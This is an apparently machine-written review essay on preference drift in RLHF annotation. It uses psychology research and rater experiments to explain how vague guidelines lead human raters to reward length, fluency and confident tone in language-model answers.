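# Preference drift in annotation: how unclear instructions lead raters to judge by surface features

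## What raters are asked to do, and what preference drift means

Companies that build large language models (LLMs) pay people, called raters, to compare the models' answers. A rater's recorded choice between two answers is a preference label. Developers use these labels to train and rank models, mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. Each label should reflect the intended criterion, which is the quality that whoever commissioned the work wanted raters to judge. Preference drift is a systematic shift of labels away from that criterion and towards surface cues, which are features a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, fluency, formatting and a confident tone.

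One explanation for preference drift is that raters are told to pick the "better" answer with little other guidance, so they have to decide for themselves what "better" means and go by what is easiest to see. But checking an answer also takes time, pay per item may reward speed, raters may not know enough to spot an error, and some people simply like long answers. Any of these could produce the same labels even if the instructions were perfectly clear.

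### One comparison, from prompt to training

A user asks an LLM whether the batter for a round cake tin 20 centimetres across will fill a square tin of the same width to the same depth. Answer A correctly explains in two sentences that the cake will be thinner, because the square tin has about 27 per cent more area (400 square centimetres against 314). Answer B runs to five paragraphs with headings. It confidently makes the false claim that tins of equal width hold equal amounts of batter, then gives sound advice about greasing the corners. A rater sees the question, both answers and a guideline, meaning the written instructions for the task. The guideline here is a single line, "Pick the more helpful answer", and the rater picks B.

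How much a rater can express depends on the interface. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on how developers collect such labels, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models, which made raters favor one response. The difference matters less because almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The resulting record doesn't include the rater's reason for choosing B over A.

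Preference labels can be used in several ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them. Raters rank outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer then uses the result to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict which one raters would choose. The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns comparisons into scores. Finally, the developer tunes the LLM towards outputs that score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use comparisons to rank rival models. In all of these uses, the label for B counts as a small piece of evidence in favour of whatever B has more of than A, including words, headings, assurance, greasing tips and a mistake about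 area.

Outsiders can rarely read the instructions that raters were given. Lambert reports that buyer and vendor usually agree on detailed instructions, but that these normally stay inside the lab. The instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, were among the first to become public.

### What counts as drift

Raters could have picked B for several reasons. One might read "helpful" as "thorough". Another might skip the arithmetic and mistake B's confident tone for knowledge. A third might notice the mistake but still value the greasing tips more than the correction. A fourth might press the wrong key, and a fifth might always pick the longer answer without reading either, because it seems to show more effort.

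Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not correct preference drift. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) gives a formula for a similar problem at a firm whose reviewers scored recordings of an AI job interviewer. The average score of a batch equals the agent's true reliability, plus the reviewers' severities, each weighted by that reviewer's share of the work, plus noise with variance σ²/n for n recordings. Scoring more recordings shrinks the noise but not the severity term, which can be large. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. If raters share a preference for longer responses, it behaves like severity, so more labels make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

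Some inconsistency is systematic, though. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which they attributed to the rater having no preference to record. But in a second dataset, where people scored how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half did.

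Honest disagreement is harder to separate from drift, because people differ over length. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of comparisons on which raters split, found that individuals frequently disagree about how much detail they want, even though earlier work had found that labels favored longer responses overall. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes the usual distinction between noise, which comes from slips or an unclear guideline, and signal, which comes from the raters' own beliefs and experience. But a rater who reads "helpful" as "thorough" because nobody explained the term produces the same labels as one who values thoroughness. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" can still be consistent, so asking the same question twice will not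 reveal the difference.

Fraud differs from drift because the rater knowingly submits labels without doing the work. Random clicking adds only noise, but always choosing the longer answer looks exactly like a shared preference for length. Attention checks catch some of this, but the inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues describe persisted among raters who passed such checks.

Raters can have good reason to choose a longer answer. In Lambert's example, the bare answer "Paris." loses to a version that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. The longer answer contains more information, so a rater who wanted information chose well. Preference drift concerns the cue weight, which is how much a surface cue affects the choice when the intended criterion is held fixed. Drift can mean that the cue weight is too high from the first label, in which case it may stay level for the whole project. It can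 also mean that the cue weight rises over a session or a project.

Detecting a constant displacement requires an outside standard, such as the area of a cake tin, while a change over time can be detected by giving raters the same items again without telling them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, used the second method with two raters. Of 80 hidden repeats, one rater kept the original label on 61 and the other on 67. One rater's share of "annoying" labels for recent papers also rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days. The share was flat within each batch, so a project that looked only within one day's work would have missed the change. Standards can also shift over shorter periods. A rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported scoring a text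 as less subjective after a run of highly subjective ones. Both examples show that raters' standards move, but neither shows them moving towards a surface cue.

Some changes in raters' criteria may even be improvements. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" to describe how people needed criteria to grade LLM outputs but discovered their criteria by grading. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) is closer to the concern about surface features. Lay users who formed criteria while looking at outputs stressed readability, format and tone, and put less weight on technical correctness. But lay users also know less about the subject, so their lack of expertise explains the pattern about as well as drift does.

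### The same problem under other names

The phrase "preference drift" has no settled meaning. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) uses it for real changes in what people want, caused by new information or social trends, and proposes a training method that gives older labels less weight. In this sense of the phrase, the older labels were right when raters made them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "annotator drift" only for labels that change over time, and lists raters' tendency to favor long answers and fluent but wrong answers as separate errors.

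Most of the relevant research uses other terms, and each suggests a cause. Survey researchers speak of satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save mental effort. The term suggests that the cause is a lack of effort. *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface* (2020) lists forms of satisficing that the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick described in 1991, including answering at random and always choosing the same point on a scale. Test theorists speak of construct-irrelevant variance, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, defines as scores depending on something other than the attribute the test is meant to measure. This term suggests a problem with the measuring instrument, without implying anything about what the rater was thinking.

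*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "discretion" from legal theory for the latitude that instructions leave raters in deciding which output is better. Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons by whether the principles on a list all favour one answer (consensus), favour different answers (conflict), or favour neither (indifference). Only consensus leaves the rater nothing to decide. In consensus cases, human labels went against the principles 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary, but their method doesn't support so strong a claim. They took their 21 principles from a separate project and had an LLM, GPT-4o, judge what each implied. The figures therefore measure disagreement with principles chosen after the labelling,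 and raters following a different instruction could have disagreed just as often.

### Agreement is not validity

Agreement is how often raters give the same label, and validity is how well the labels track the intended criterion. If nine raters in ten choose the wrong answer about the cake tin, agreement is high but validity is low. Projects tend to report agreement because they can calculate it from the labels alone, whereas measuring validity requires something to compare the labels with. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers commonly assume agreement implies validity.

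*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM judges (language models that rate in place of people), shows that reliability statistics can miss a length bias. It uses simulated scores with such a bias built in. Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the LLM scores, but the five earlier steps of the reliability analysis had not detected this. Because the data are simulated, the example does not show how often such statistics miss a length bias.

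Some kinds of consistency indicate a rater's validity better than others. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), a rater's internal consistency across questionnaire items had almost no correlation with its validity (0.02), while its stability when the instructions were reworded correlated with validity fairly well (0.71). The raters were all language models, and we can only guess whether human raters would show the same pattern.

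### Whose standard?

All of this assumes an intended criterion. If the instruction is "which do you like more?" and the sponsor wants to know exactly that, a rater who chooses long answers because they like them has done the job properly. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should choose between descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, as in a survey, and prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one view set out in the guideline. Disagreement may itself be the finding in a descriptive project, but in a prescriptive one it means that somebody misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was inadequate.

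Röttger and colleagues split 60 raters into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the group received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
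| A question about criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters asked to apply a standard that was not spelled out agreed with each other about as much as raters asked for their personal opinion, and the posts that divided raters did not differ systematically between the two groups. "Pick the more helpful answer" resembles the last row. The experiment is limited as evidence about drift because it concerned hate speech, measured only agreement, and did not test what the under-instructed raters relied on.

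Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, applied the distinction to preference data for LLMs and added another: whether a project names the qualities it wants or asks broadly which output is better. A project can name a quality without defining it. They classify Anthropic's helpfulness data as specific, because the project named a trait, but also as descriptive, because raters decided what the trait meant. They suggest that broad questions may encourage shortcuts such as judging by length, but they did not test this.

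Coyne's distinction concerns the standing of the rater's judgment. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them at will. Under *evidence*, raters supply information that the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Under *authority*, raters decide, as a representative group with some right to settle the matter. Coyne does not take up long answers as a test case, but the consequences are fairly direct:

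| Role of the rater | A taste for long answers is |
|---|---|
| Extension | an error, unless the designers share it |
| Evidence about facts | an error |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | data, if the raters represent the community |
| Authority | data, and a reason for the designers to act |

The right way to check raters' work depends on their role. Coyne argues that comparing their answers with the designers' own suits extension, and that measuring agreement between raters suits extension and factual evidence. Neither check suits the other two roles, where a good sample of raters may give varied answers. Coyne would therefore have raters judge each quality separately, with factual accuracy treated as evidence and style mostly as extension. A single choice between the cake answers mixes accuracy and style.

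The table covers tastes, but only some of the raters who picked B did so out of taste. The rater who mistook confidence for knowledge wanted a correct answer and would presumably switch after seeing the arithmetic. That label is a mistake by the rater's own standard, and treating the rater as the authority doesn't make it valid data.

Real projects seldom make raters' role clear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT was being aligned to their own preferences, which is the extension role, yet they instructed raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as the evidence role. Unclear instructions lead to what Coyne calls fragmentation, in which some raters guess at company policy, some track an independent standard, and some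 in effect cast a vote. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. It also means that, within a single dataset, the same preference for longer outputs can be an error in one rater's labels and data in another's.

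## Theory: why an unclear criterion shifts weight to surface cues

A vague instruction explains why raters disagree, but not why their guesses would lean the same way. If five people each decide privately what "helpful" means, their labels might scatter. For the labels to drift, something has to lead most raters to favour length, polish and assurance. Psychologists who study judgment, surveys and choice have described several such influences, most of them long before language models existed. Some depend on the question being unclear, while others operate even when it is clear.

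### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed that people often deal with a hard question by answering an easier one, which they called attribute substitution. Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002) describes how a person sets out to assess one attribute of an object (the target), but instead assesses a related, more accessible attribute and gives the result as the answer to the original question.

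One of the tests used an invented graduate student, Tom W., described as an orderly, rather dull man with a taste for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The experimenters had written the description to fit the smaller fields, and they told the third group that it came from tests of doubtful validity. Sound answers would therefore have followed the size of the fields, but the likelihood rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

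A rater comparing the two cake answers may make a similar substitution and judge how thorough each answer looks, which takes one glance, instead of how helpful it is.

But the question about Tom W. was not ambiguous. Kahneman argues that educated people know probability doesn't mean resemblance, but don't notice that they have answered a different question. Substitution could therefore produce labels led by surface cues even under a perfect guideline. Ambiguity mostly makes the error harder to correct. On Kahneman's account, an intuitive answer stands unless a rule the person accepts comes to mind early enough to override it. He cites an experiment in which people told to think as statisticians made more use of base rates (here, the sizes of the fields). A guideline that a false answer loses, however well presented, would give raters such a rule. If they are told only to "pick the more helpful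 answer", they can choose the longer one without breaking any rule.

A vague criterion also makes it harder to tell whether a rater has substituted a different question or interpreted the one asked. Kahneman accepts that someone might reasonably interpret a question about who will win a basketball game as a question about which team is stronger. Judging what is "helpful" is closer to that case than to Tom W., so a rater who takes the word to mean "thorough" hasn't made an error that rechecking would reveal.

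The substitute can also be whatever the person was just thinking about. In a study that Kahneman describes, students reported how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but they correlated 0.66 when the dating question came first. Similarly, a rater who has just scrolled through five paragraphs with headings may judge the response by its length, which is fresh in mind.

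### When checking is not worth the trouble

Satisficing means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. It is closer to a decision than substitution, which people do without noticing. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, examined whether survey respondents often satisfice when finding the best answer takes a lot of effort. Krosnick's later statement of the theory, *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), covers both respondents who search their memories carelessly and those who don't search at all. A respondent who skips the search may look for an answer that is easy to choose and defend, and for a rater comparing two texts, that is often the longer one.

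People should be more likely to satisfice as a task gets harder and as their ability and motivation fall. Working out what a question means is part of the task, so an unclear guideline takes more effort to apply. It also lowers the expected benefit of that effort.

Suppose that a right label is worth 10 to a rater, in money or satisfaction. Checking the facts takes time and effort that the rater values at 2, and it changes the rater's answer 30 per cent of the time. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that accuracy counts expects to gain 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7 from checking, so they check. A rater who is only 40 per cent sure expects to gain 1.2, so they don't. The two have the same pay and knowledge, and checking takes them the same effort. But checking is worthwhile only for a rater who is more than about 67 per cent sure, so a fairly modest doubt about the criterion is enough to change what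 a rater does.

The example favours checking because it assumes that changing the answer does no harm if accuracy turns out not to count. Suppose instead that, when accuracy does not count, the change turns a right label into a wrong one. If *p* is the rater's confidence that accuracy counts, the expected gain becomes 3 × (2*p* − 1), and the break-even point rises to about 83 per cent. A rater whose confidence is below 50 per cent would keep the original answer even after finding the mistake.

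### Preferences made on the spot

Sometimes the rater has no settled view to report. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering the question, mainly that equivalent ways of asking produce different preferences. In one problem, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67 per cent picked that programme. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

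Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath explained the gap by how people think in each task. People who have to choose can take the option that is better on the most important attribute, which is easier than weighing the attributes against each other and easier to justify afterwards, while people who have to fill in a missing figure can't avoid the weighing. The researchers called the extra weight that people give to the most important attribute when choosing the prominence effect.

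Preference labels are choices, so the effect should apply to them. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the prominent attribute, which it describes as the "most important or salient" one, gains weight in any task where the goal is to tell options apart. If raters know that accuracy matters most, a forced choice should give it extra weight, but if nobody has told them what matters most, the attribute that stands out on the screen may take its place. This last step is a conjecture, because the prominent attribute in the road-safety problem was the number of deaths, which is hardly a surface cue.

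A guideline could also settle how much good advice about greasing the tin makes up for a mistake about its area. Without one, raters have to decide this for themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply Slovic's work to RLHF, regard the resulting labels as partial signal because they reflect what a rater gave weight to at that moment but don't transfer reliably to other contexts. They also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, so the theory should matter most when the answers are close in quality or differ in several ways.

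### One impression spreading to others

Even raters who try to judge accuracy may be swayed by their overall impression. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Those who saw the warm version were about evenly split on whether they liked his accent, but the great majority of those who saw the cold version disliked it. Another 34 students watched the interviews without sound and rated his appearance about the same in both, so his looks had not changed between versions.

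When the experimenters asked directly, most students denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their ratings. Those who saw the cold version had the influence backwards, believing that his accent and manner had made them like him less. Asking raters whether length swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak and a strong halo effect. In the weak effect, people use their overall impression to fill gaps in what they know or to interpret an ambiguous term. For example, "impetuous" suggests different behaviour in a friendly person than in a hostile one. In the strong effect, the impression changes how people judge something they can clearly see or hear for themselves, such as an accent. Ambiguity contributes only to the weak effect, so defining "clear" or "complete" should reduce that effect but wouldn't remove the strong one.

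Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment that is the closest case to a rater's work. Male students gave an essay higher marks if they believed an attractive woman had written it. The difference was largest when the essay was poor, even though the students had the whole text in front of them. The parallel with preference labels is imperfect because a halo spreads from an overall impression to particular qualities, and most preference labels record only the overall impression. The halo effect should matter most when raters score several qualities, or consider them one by one before choosing.

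### Ease of reading taken as a sign of truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), 229 undergraduates judged whether statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. The statements were printed in colours that were more or less easy to read, and the students judged the easily read ones true more often. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, and *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) notes that attempts to vary fluency through visual contrast have given mixed results.

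Repetition has a more reliable effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after correcting for the inflated results of small studies. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process and people mistake that ease for truth. Ye and colleagues also discuss another explanation, that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory. If that is the main cause, the finding applies less well to polished prose that the rater has never seen. Experiments that directly vary the tone of an answer are better evidence about raters.

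Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, argue that people interpret a feeling of ease through whichever everyday theory of the mind the task brings up. People asked whether they have seen a word before take ease as a sign of familiarity, while people asked how long the word was on the screen take it as a sign that the word was shown for longer. "Which answer is more helpful?" could bring up several theories, and on most of them (such as that ease means the answer explains things well, or that the writer knows the subject) ease counts in the answer's favour.

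Naming accuracy as the criterion does not fully solve the problem, because people asked about truth can also rely on how easy a statement is to process. Having accuracy in mind while reading seems to help. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes an experiment in which one group first rated statements for interest and another rated them for truthfulness. Repetition later made the statements seem truer to the first group but not to the second. One proposed reason is that people who judge truth at the outset store a "true" or "false" tag with the statement. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024) found that moderators, too, rated repeated falsehoods as more accurate. A rater who reads two answers with only "helpful" in mind may be in a similar position to the group that rated interest, though raters normally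 read and judge in one sitting and that group did not.

Pairwise comparison probably makes the problem worse. According to Schwarz and colleagues, ease affects judgment more when it changes from one item to the next, as it would when a rater reads a polished answer beside a clumsy one. They also report that people discount the feeling of ease once they trace it to an irrelevant source, such as a hard-to-read font. A guideline that warns raters about polish might lead them to discount it in the same way.

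### Why more raters do not help

The effect of a shared cue on a group of raters can be worked out from the Bradley-Terry formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the probability that a rater prefers one answer as the sigmoid of the difference between the two answers' rewards. The sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50 per cent. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the formula amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the answers' features. A surface cue can then enter as one more feature:

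P(A preferred) = σ(quality difference + cue weight × cue difference)

Both differences are A minus B. Suppose A is the worse answer, with a quality difference of −0.5, but it is longer, and its length contributes +0.8. The sum is +0.3, so a single rater picks A 57 per cent of the time. The table compares this case with one where length contributes nothing and one where it contributes more. The figures hold if all raters have the same cue weight and decide independently.

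| Contribution of the cue | One rater picks the worse answer | Majority of 5 does | Majority of 101 does | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 28% | under 1% | 53% |
| +0.8 | 57% | 64% | 93% | 51% |
| +2.0 | 82% | 95% | over 99% | 70% |

A large panel corrects its members' mistakes when there is no cue, but a cue of +0.8 turns a slight individual lean into near-certain error by the panel. As the cue strengthens, agreement dips a little and then climbs to its highest level where the labels are worst, so a project that tracked only agreement would mistake the bottom row for its best data. A related problem can arise within one person's answers. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* started from the prediction that low-effort answering would artificially raise a questionnaire's internal consistency, and its title reports that inflation.

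Cue weights that differ between raters do much less harm than shared ones. If half the raters favoured length by 0.8 and the other half disfavoured it by the same amount, the pool would pick the worse answer about 39 per cent of the time, almost the same as with no cue. Averaging cancels the differences between raters and leaves only the shared part of the cue weight. Substitution, satisficing and fluency can all add to that shared part because they can all favour the same kind of answer.

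The labels alone don't separate the two terms in the formula. In their survey, Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater chose the second answer, which was right but also longer and more careful in tone. A reward model fitted to many such pairs can give higher scores to longer answers, and training on those scores then makes answers longer.

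### When going by the cue makes sense

A rater who always picked the longer answer would have labelled the PRISM pair correctly and quickly. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that fluency and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) supports this view. After a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, participants began to judge them as less true.

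In the checking example, if checking changes the answer 30 per cent of the time, the first impression was right the other 70 per cent (assuming that checks are reliable). If first impressions were right 85 per cent of the time, checking would gain at most 1.5 and still cost 2, so even a rater who was certain that accuracy counted would be better off skipping it. So a rater who can't observe quality directly may have a good reason to give a cue some weight, and a positive cue weight doesn't show that the rater is careless or confused.

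The defence weakens when something other than quality produces the cue. In Kahneman's example, blurred outlines are a good sign that a mountain is far away, but on hazy days people overestimate the distance, even though they can see the haze and could allow for it. Human authors usually need some knowledge of a subject to write a long and fluent explanation of it, but an LLM can write one with or without that knowledge.

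Raters could in principle learn that the cue no longer works, as participants in *Reversing the Truth Effect* did. But those participants had a learning phase, and a rater who never finds out which labels were wrong has nothing to learn from. It is also unclear how widely such learning generalises. Schwarz and colleagues doubt that it extends beyond the particular setting and source of fluency, while *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports that what participants learned from colour contrast carried over to repeated statements.

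Even a surface cue that is usually right is a poor basis for pooled labels. Suppose the longer answer is better 70 per cent of the time. If 101 raters all judge by length, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, because they all make the same mistakes, and the sponsor has paid for 100 labels that add no information. If each rater instead made an independent judgment that was right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong.

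### Telling an unclear criterion from costly checking

In the example, even a rater who is certain that accuracy counts expects to gain only 3 from checking, and will stop checking if the effort outweighs that gain. A project can separate the effects of effort and ambiguity by changing only one part of the task.

| Change to the task | If checking cost is the only cause | If the criterion is unclear |
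|---|---|---|
| Show raters the factual error, so that checking is free | They pick the accurate answer | Some still pick the longer answer, because they doubt that the error decides the matter |
| State that accuracy comes first, with checking as costly as before | No change | Cue weight falls |
| Pay more for right labels | More checking and more accurate labels | Little gain from raters who think that accuracy probably doesn't count |

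The last row uses the stricter version of the example, in which changing the answer can do harm. A rater who is 40 per cent sure that accuracy counts would then keep the longer answer at any rate of pay.

Results on incentives suggest that laziness is not the full explanation. Slovic recounts that larger payoffs did not eliminate preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. The reversals disappeared only in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ye and colleagues likewise cite evidence that the illusory truth effect persists when people have an incentive to be accurate. But the criterion was clear in both cases, so these results do not show that ambiguity is the cause.

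The example also implies that clearer instructions should help most with answers that take moderate effort to verify. In its simpler version, a clear statement that accuracy counts raises the expected gain from checking from 3*p* to 3. For a rater who was 40 per cent sure that accuracy counts, this changes the decision only if the effort of checking is between 1.2 and 3. Below that range the rater checks anyway, and above it the rater won't check however clear the instructions are. If effort were the only reason raters relied on surface cues, clearer instructions should make no difference at any level of effort.

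An experiment that replaces a one-line guideline with a detailed one can't isolate the effect of an unclear criterion, because the detailed guideline may also make checking easier by telling raters where to look. A better test would change only the stated criterion. Even in that test, raters given a clear criterion should still rely somewhat on surface cues, since attribute substitution and the strong halo effect both occur when the question is clear.

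## Experiments that change the question or the instructions

The experiment that comes closest to changing only the stated criterion is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Instead of text, participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that differed in the question, the training or what the screen showed. Everyone first learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers could calculate each path's value and check which criterion a person's choices followed.

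### Two ways to judge a path

The vehicle loses 1 point for each move on plain road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock takes 1 away. The trip ends when the vehicle reaches its destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. Most of the paths were three moves long, so people usually saw only part of a trip.

A rater can judge such a path by its partial return, which is the number of points collected so far, or by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best a driver could have done from the same square. Suppose path A picks up a coin, while path B collects nothing but ends four squares closer to the destination. On plain road, partial return favours A because it is 1 point ahead so far, but regret favours B because the best total A can still reach is 3 points lower than B's.

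Most RLHF methods assume that people choose by partial return. If they choose by regret instead, a reward model can learn the wrong values from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could move people towards whichever rule a method assumes. Their results bear on preference drift because a rater can read partial return off the screen but has to think about moves that haven't happened yet to judge regret. Partial return is therefore roughly a surface cue, although it is also a real component of the score.

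### Changing only the question

In one experiment, the groups differed only in the question they answered. Each group had nine people, and each person labelled 50 pairs. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would favour partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they hoped would favour regret.

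The question about immediate outcomes raised the share of choices that matched partial return from 54.8 to 65.2 per cent (p = 0.016). With the question about decision-making, 68.7 per cent of choices matched regret, about the same as the 69.9 per cent in the control group.

The experiment shows that wording can change how people label the same paths, even when their pay and knowledge of the rules are the same. People who were asked "Which path do you prefer?", a very open question, followed regret more often than partial return, the visible score. They moved towards that score only when the question directed them to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a vague question makes people rely on what is easy to see.

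Regret may be easier to judge than it sounds, since people can see at a glance whether the vehicle is heading for its destination. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that people can follow this criterion intuitively. Unlike raters who are told to pick the "more helpful" answer, the participants had also just learned exactly what the vehicle was supposed to achieve.

A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place on the grid. Luck could now make a good decision turn out badly, so the researchers separated regret, which ignores luck, from a third rule that counts where the vehicle actually ended up. They tried to favour the third rule by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question did not significantly increase the match with that rule, but it made choices fit regret significantly better. The decision-making question had no significant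 effect here either. Someone who rewrites a guideline could likewise change the labels in a way they didn't intend.

### Showing the answer and training the rater

Two other changes had larger effects. In the first, participants saw each path's partial return or its regret but were not told to use it. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs. They labelled the first six without guidance, then saw the rule and a worked example, and received feedback on the other twelve. The researchers also warned them against some ways of choosing. For example, they told the partial-return group not to reward a path for what might happen later.

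The table gives the share of choices that matched the rule each change was meant to favour.

| What changed | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Figure on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
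| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |
| Question only, with tunnels | Outcome, including luck | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | No |
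| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | No |

People leaned towards whichever figure was on the screen, even though the question never mentioned it. The figure may have spared them the work of calculating, or they may have taken it as a sign of what the researchers cared about. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, one based on the effort of checking and the other on an unclear criterion.

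The training results also mix two effects, training and wording, because trained participants answered a different question from the control group, such as "which path has the highest score so far?". Still, the partial-return group followed a rule that they only partly accepted. They rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant "always agreed", while the regret group rated their agreement with their own rule at 6.3. This result is encouraging for a developer who wants raters to apply the developer's standard instead of their own.

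Training in regret did not carry over to a new task. After the same lessons, participants learned a second game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth under different scoring rules. Those trained in partial return still followed their rule (p < 0.01 on the main test, though only 0.049 on a simpler count of matching choices), but those trained in regret did no better than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame mental fatigue. The regret group found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out regret, but their average difficulty rating was 2.4 out of 7, near the easy end. The researchers also point out that the control group already followed regret on 73 per cent of choices, which left less room to improve.

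The researchers then fitted reward functions to the labels and checked how well a vehicle guided by those functions would drive. Labels generally led to near-optimal driving more often than the control labels did when the experiment changed only the question or the screen display in the original game, or trained people for a new game. Even the regret training that had failed to change people's choices in the new game had this effect. However, training in partial return for the original game made driving worse, probably because the sample contained too few paths that ended early, which that method needs. Adding 50 artificial labels for such paths improved the results. Labels that follow the intended rule more closely therefore do not guarantee a better reward model.

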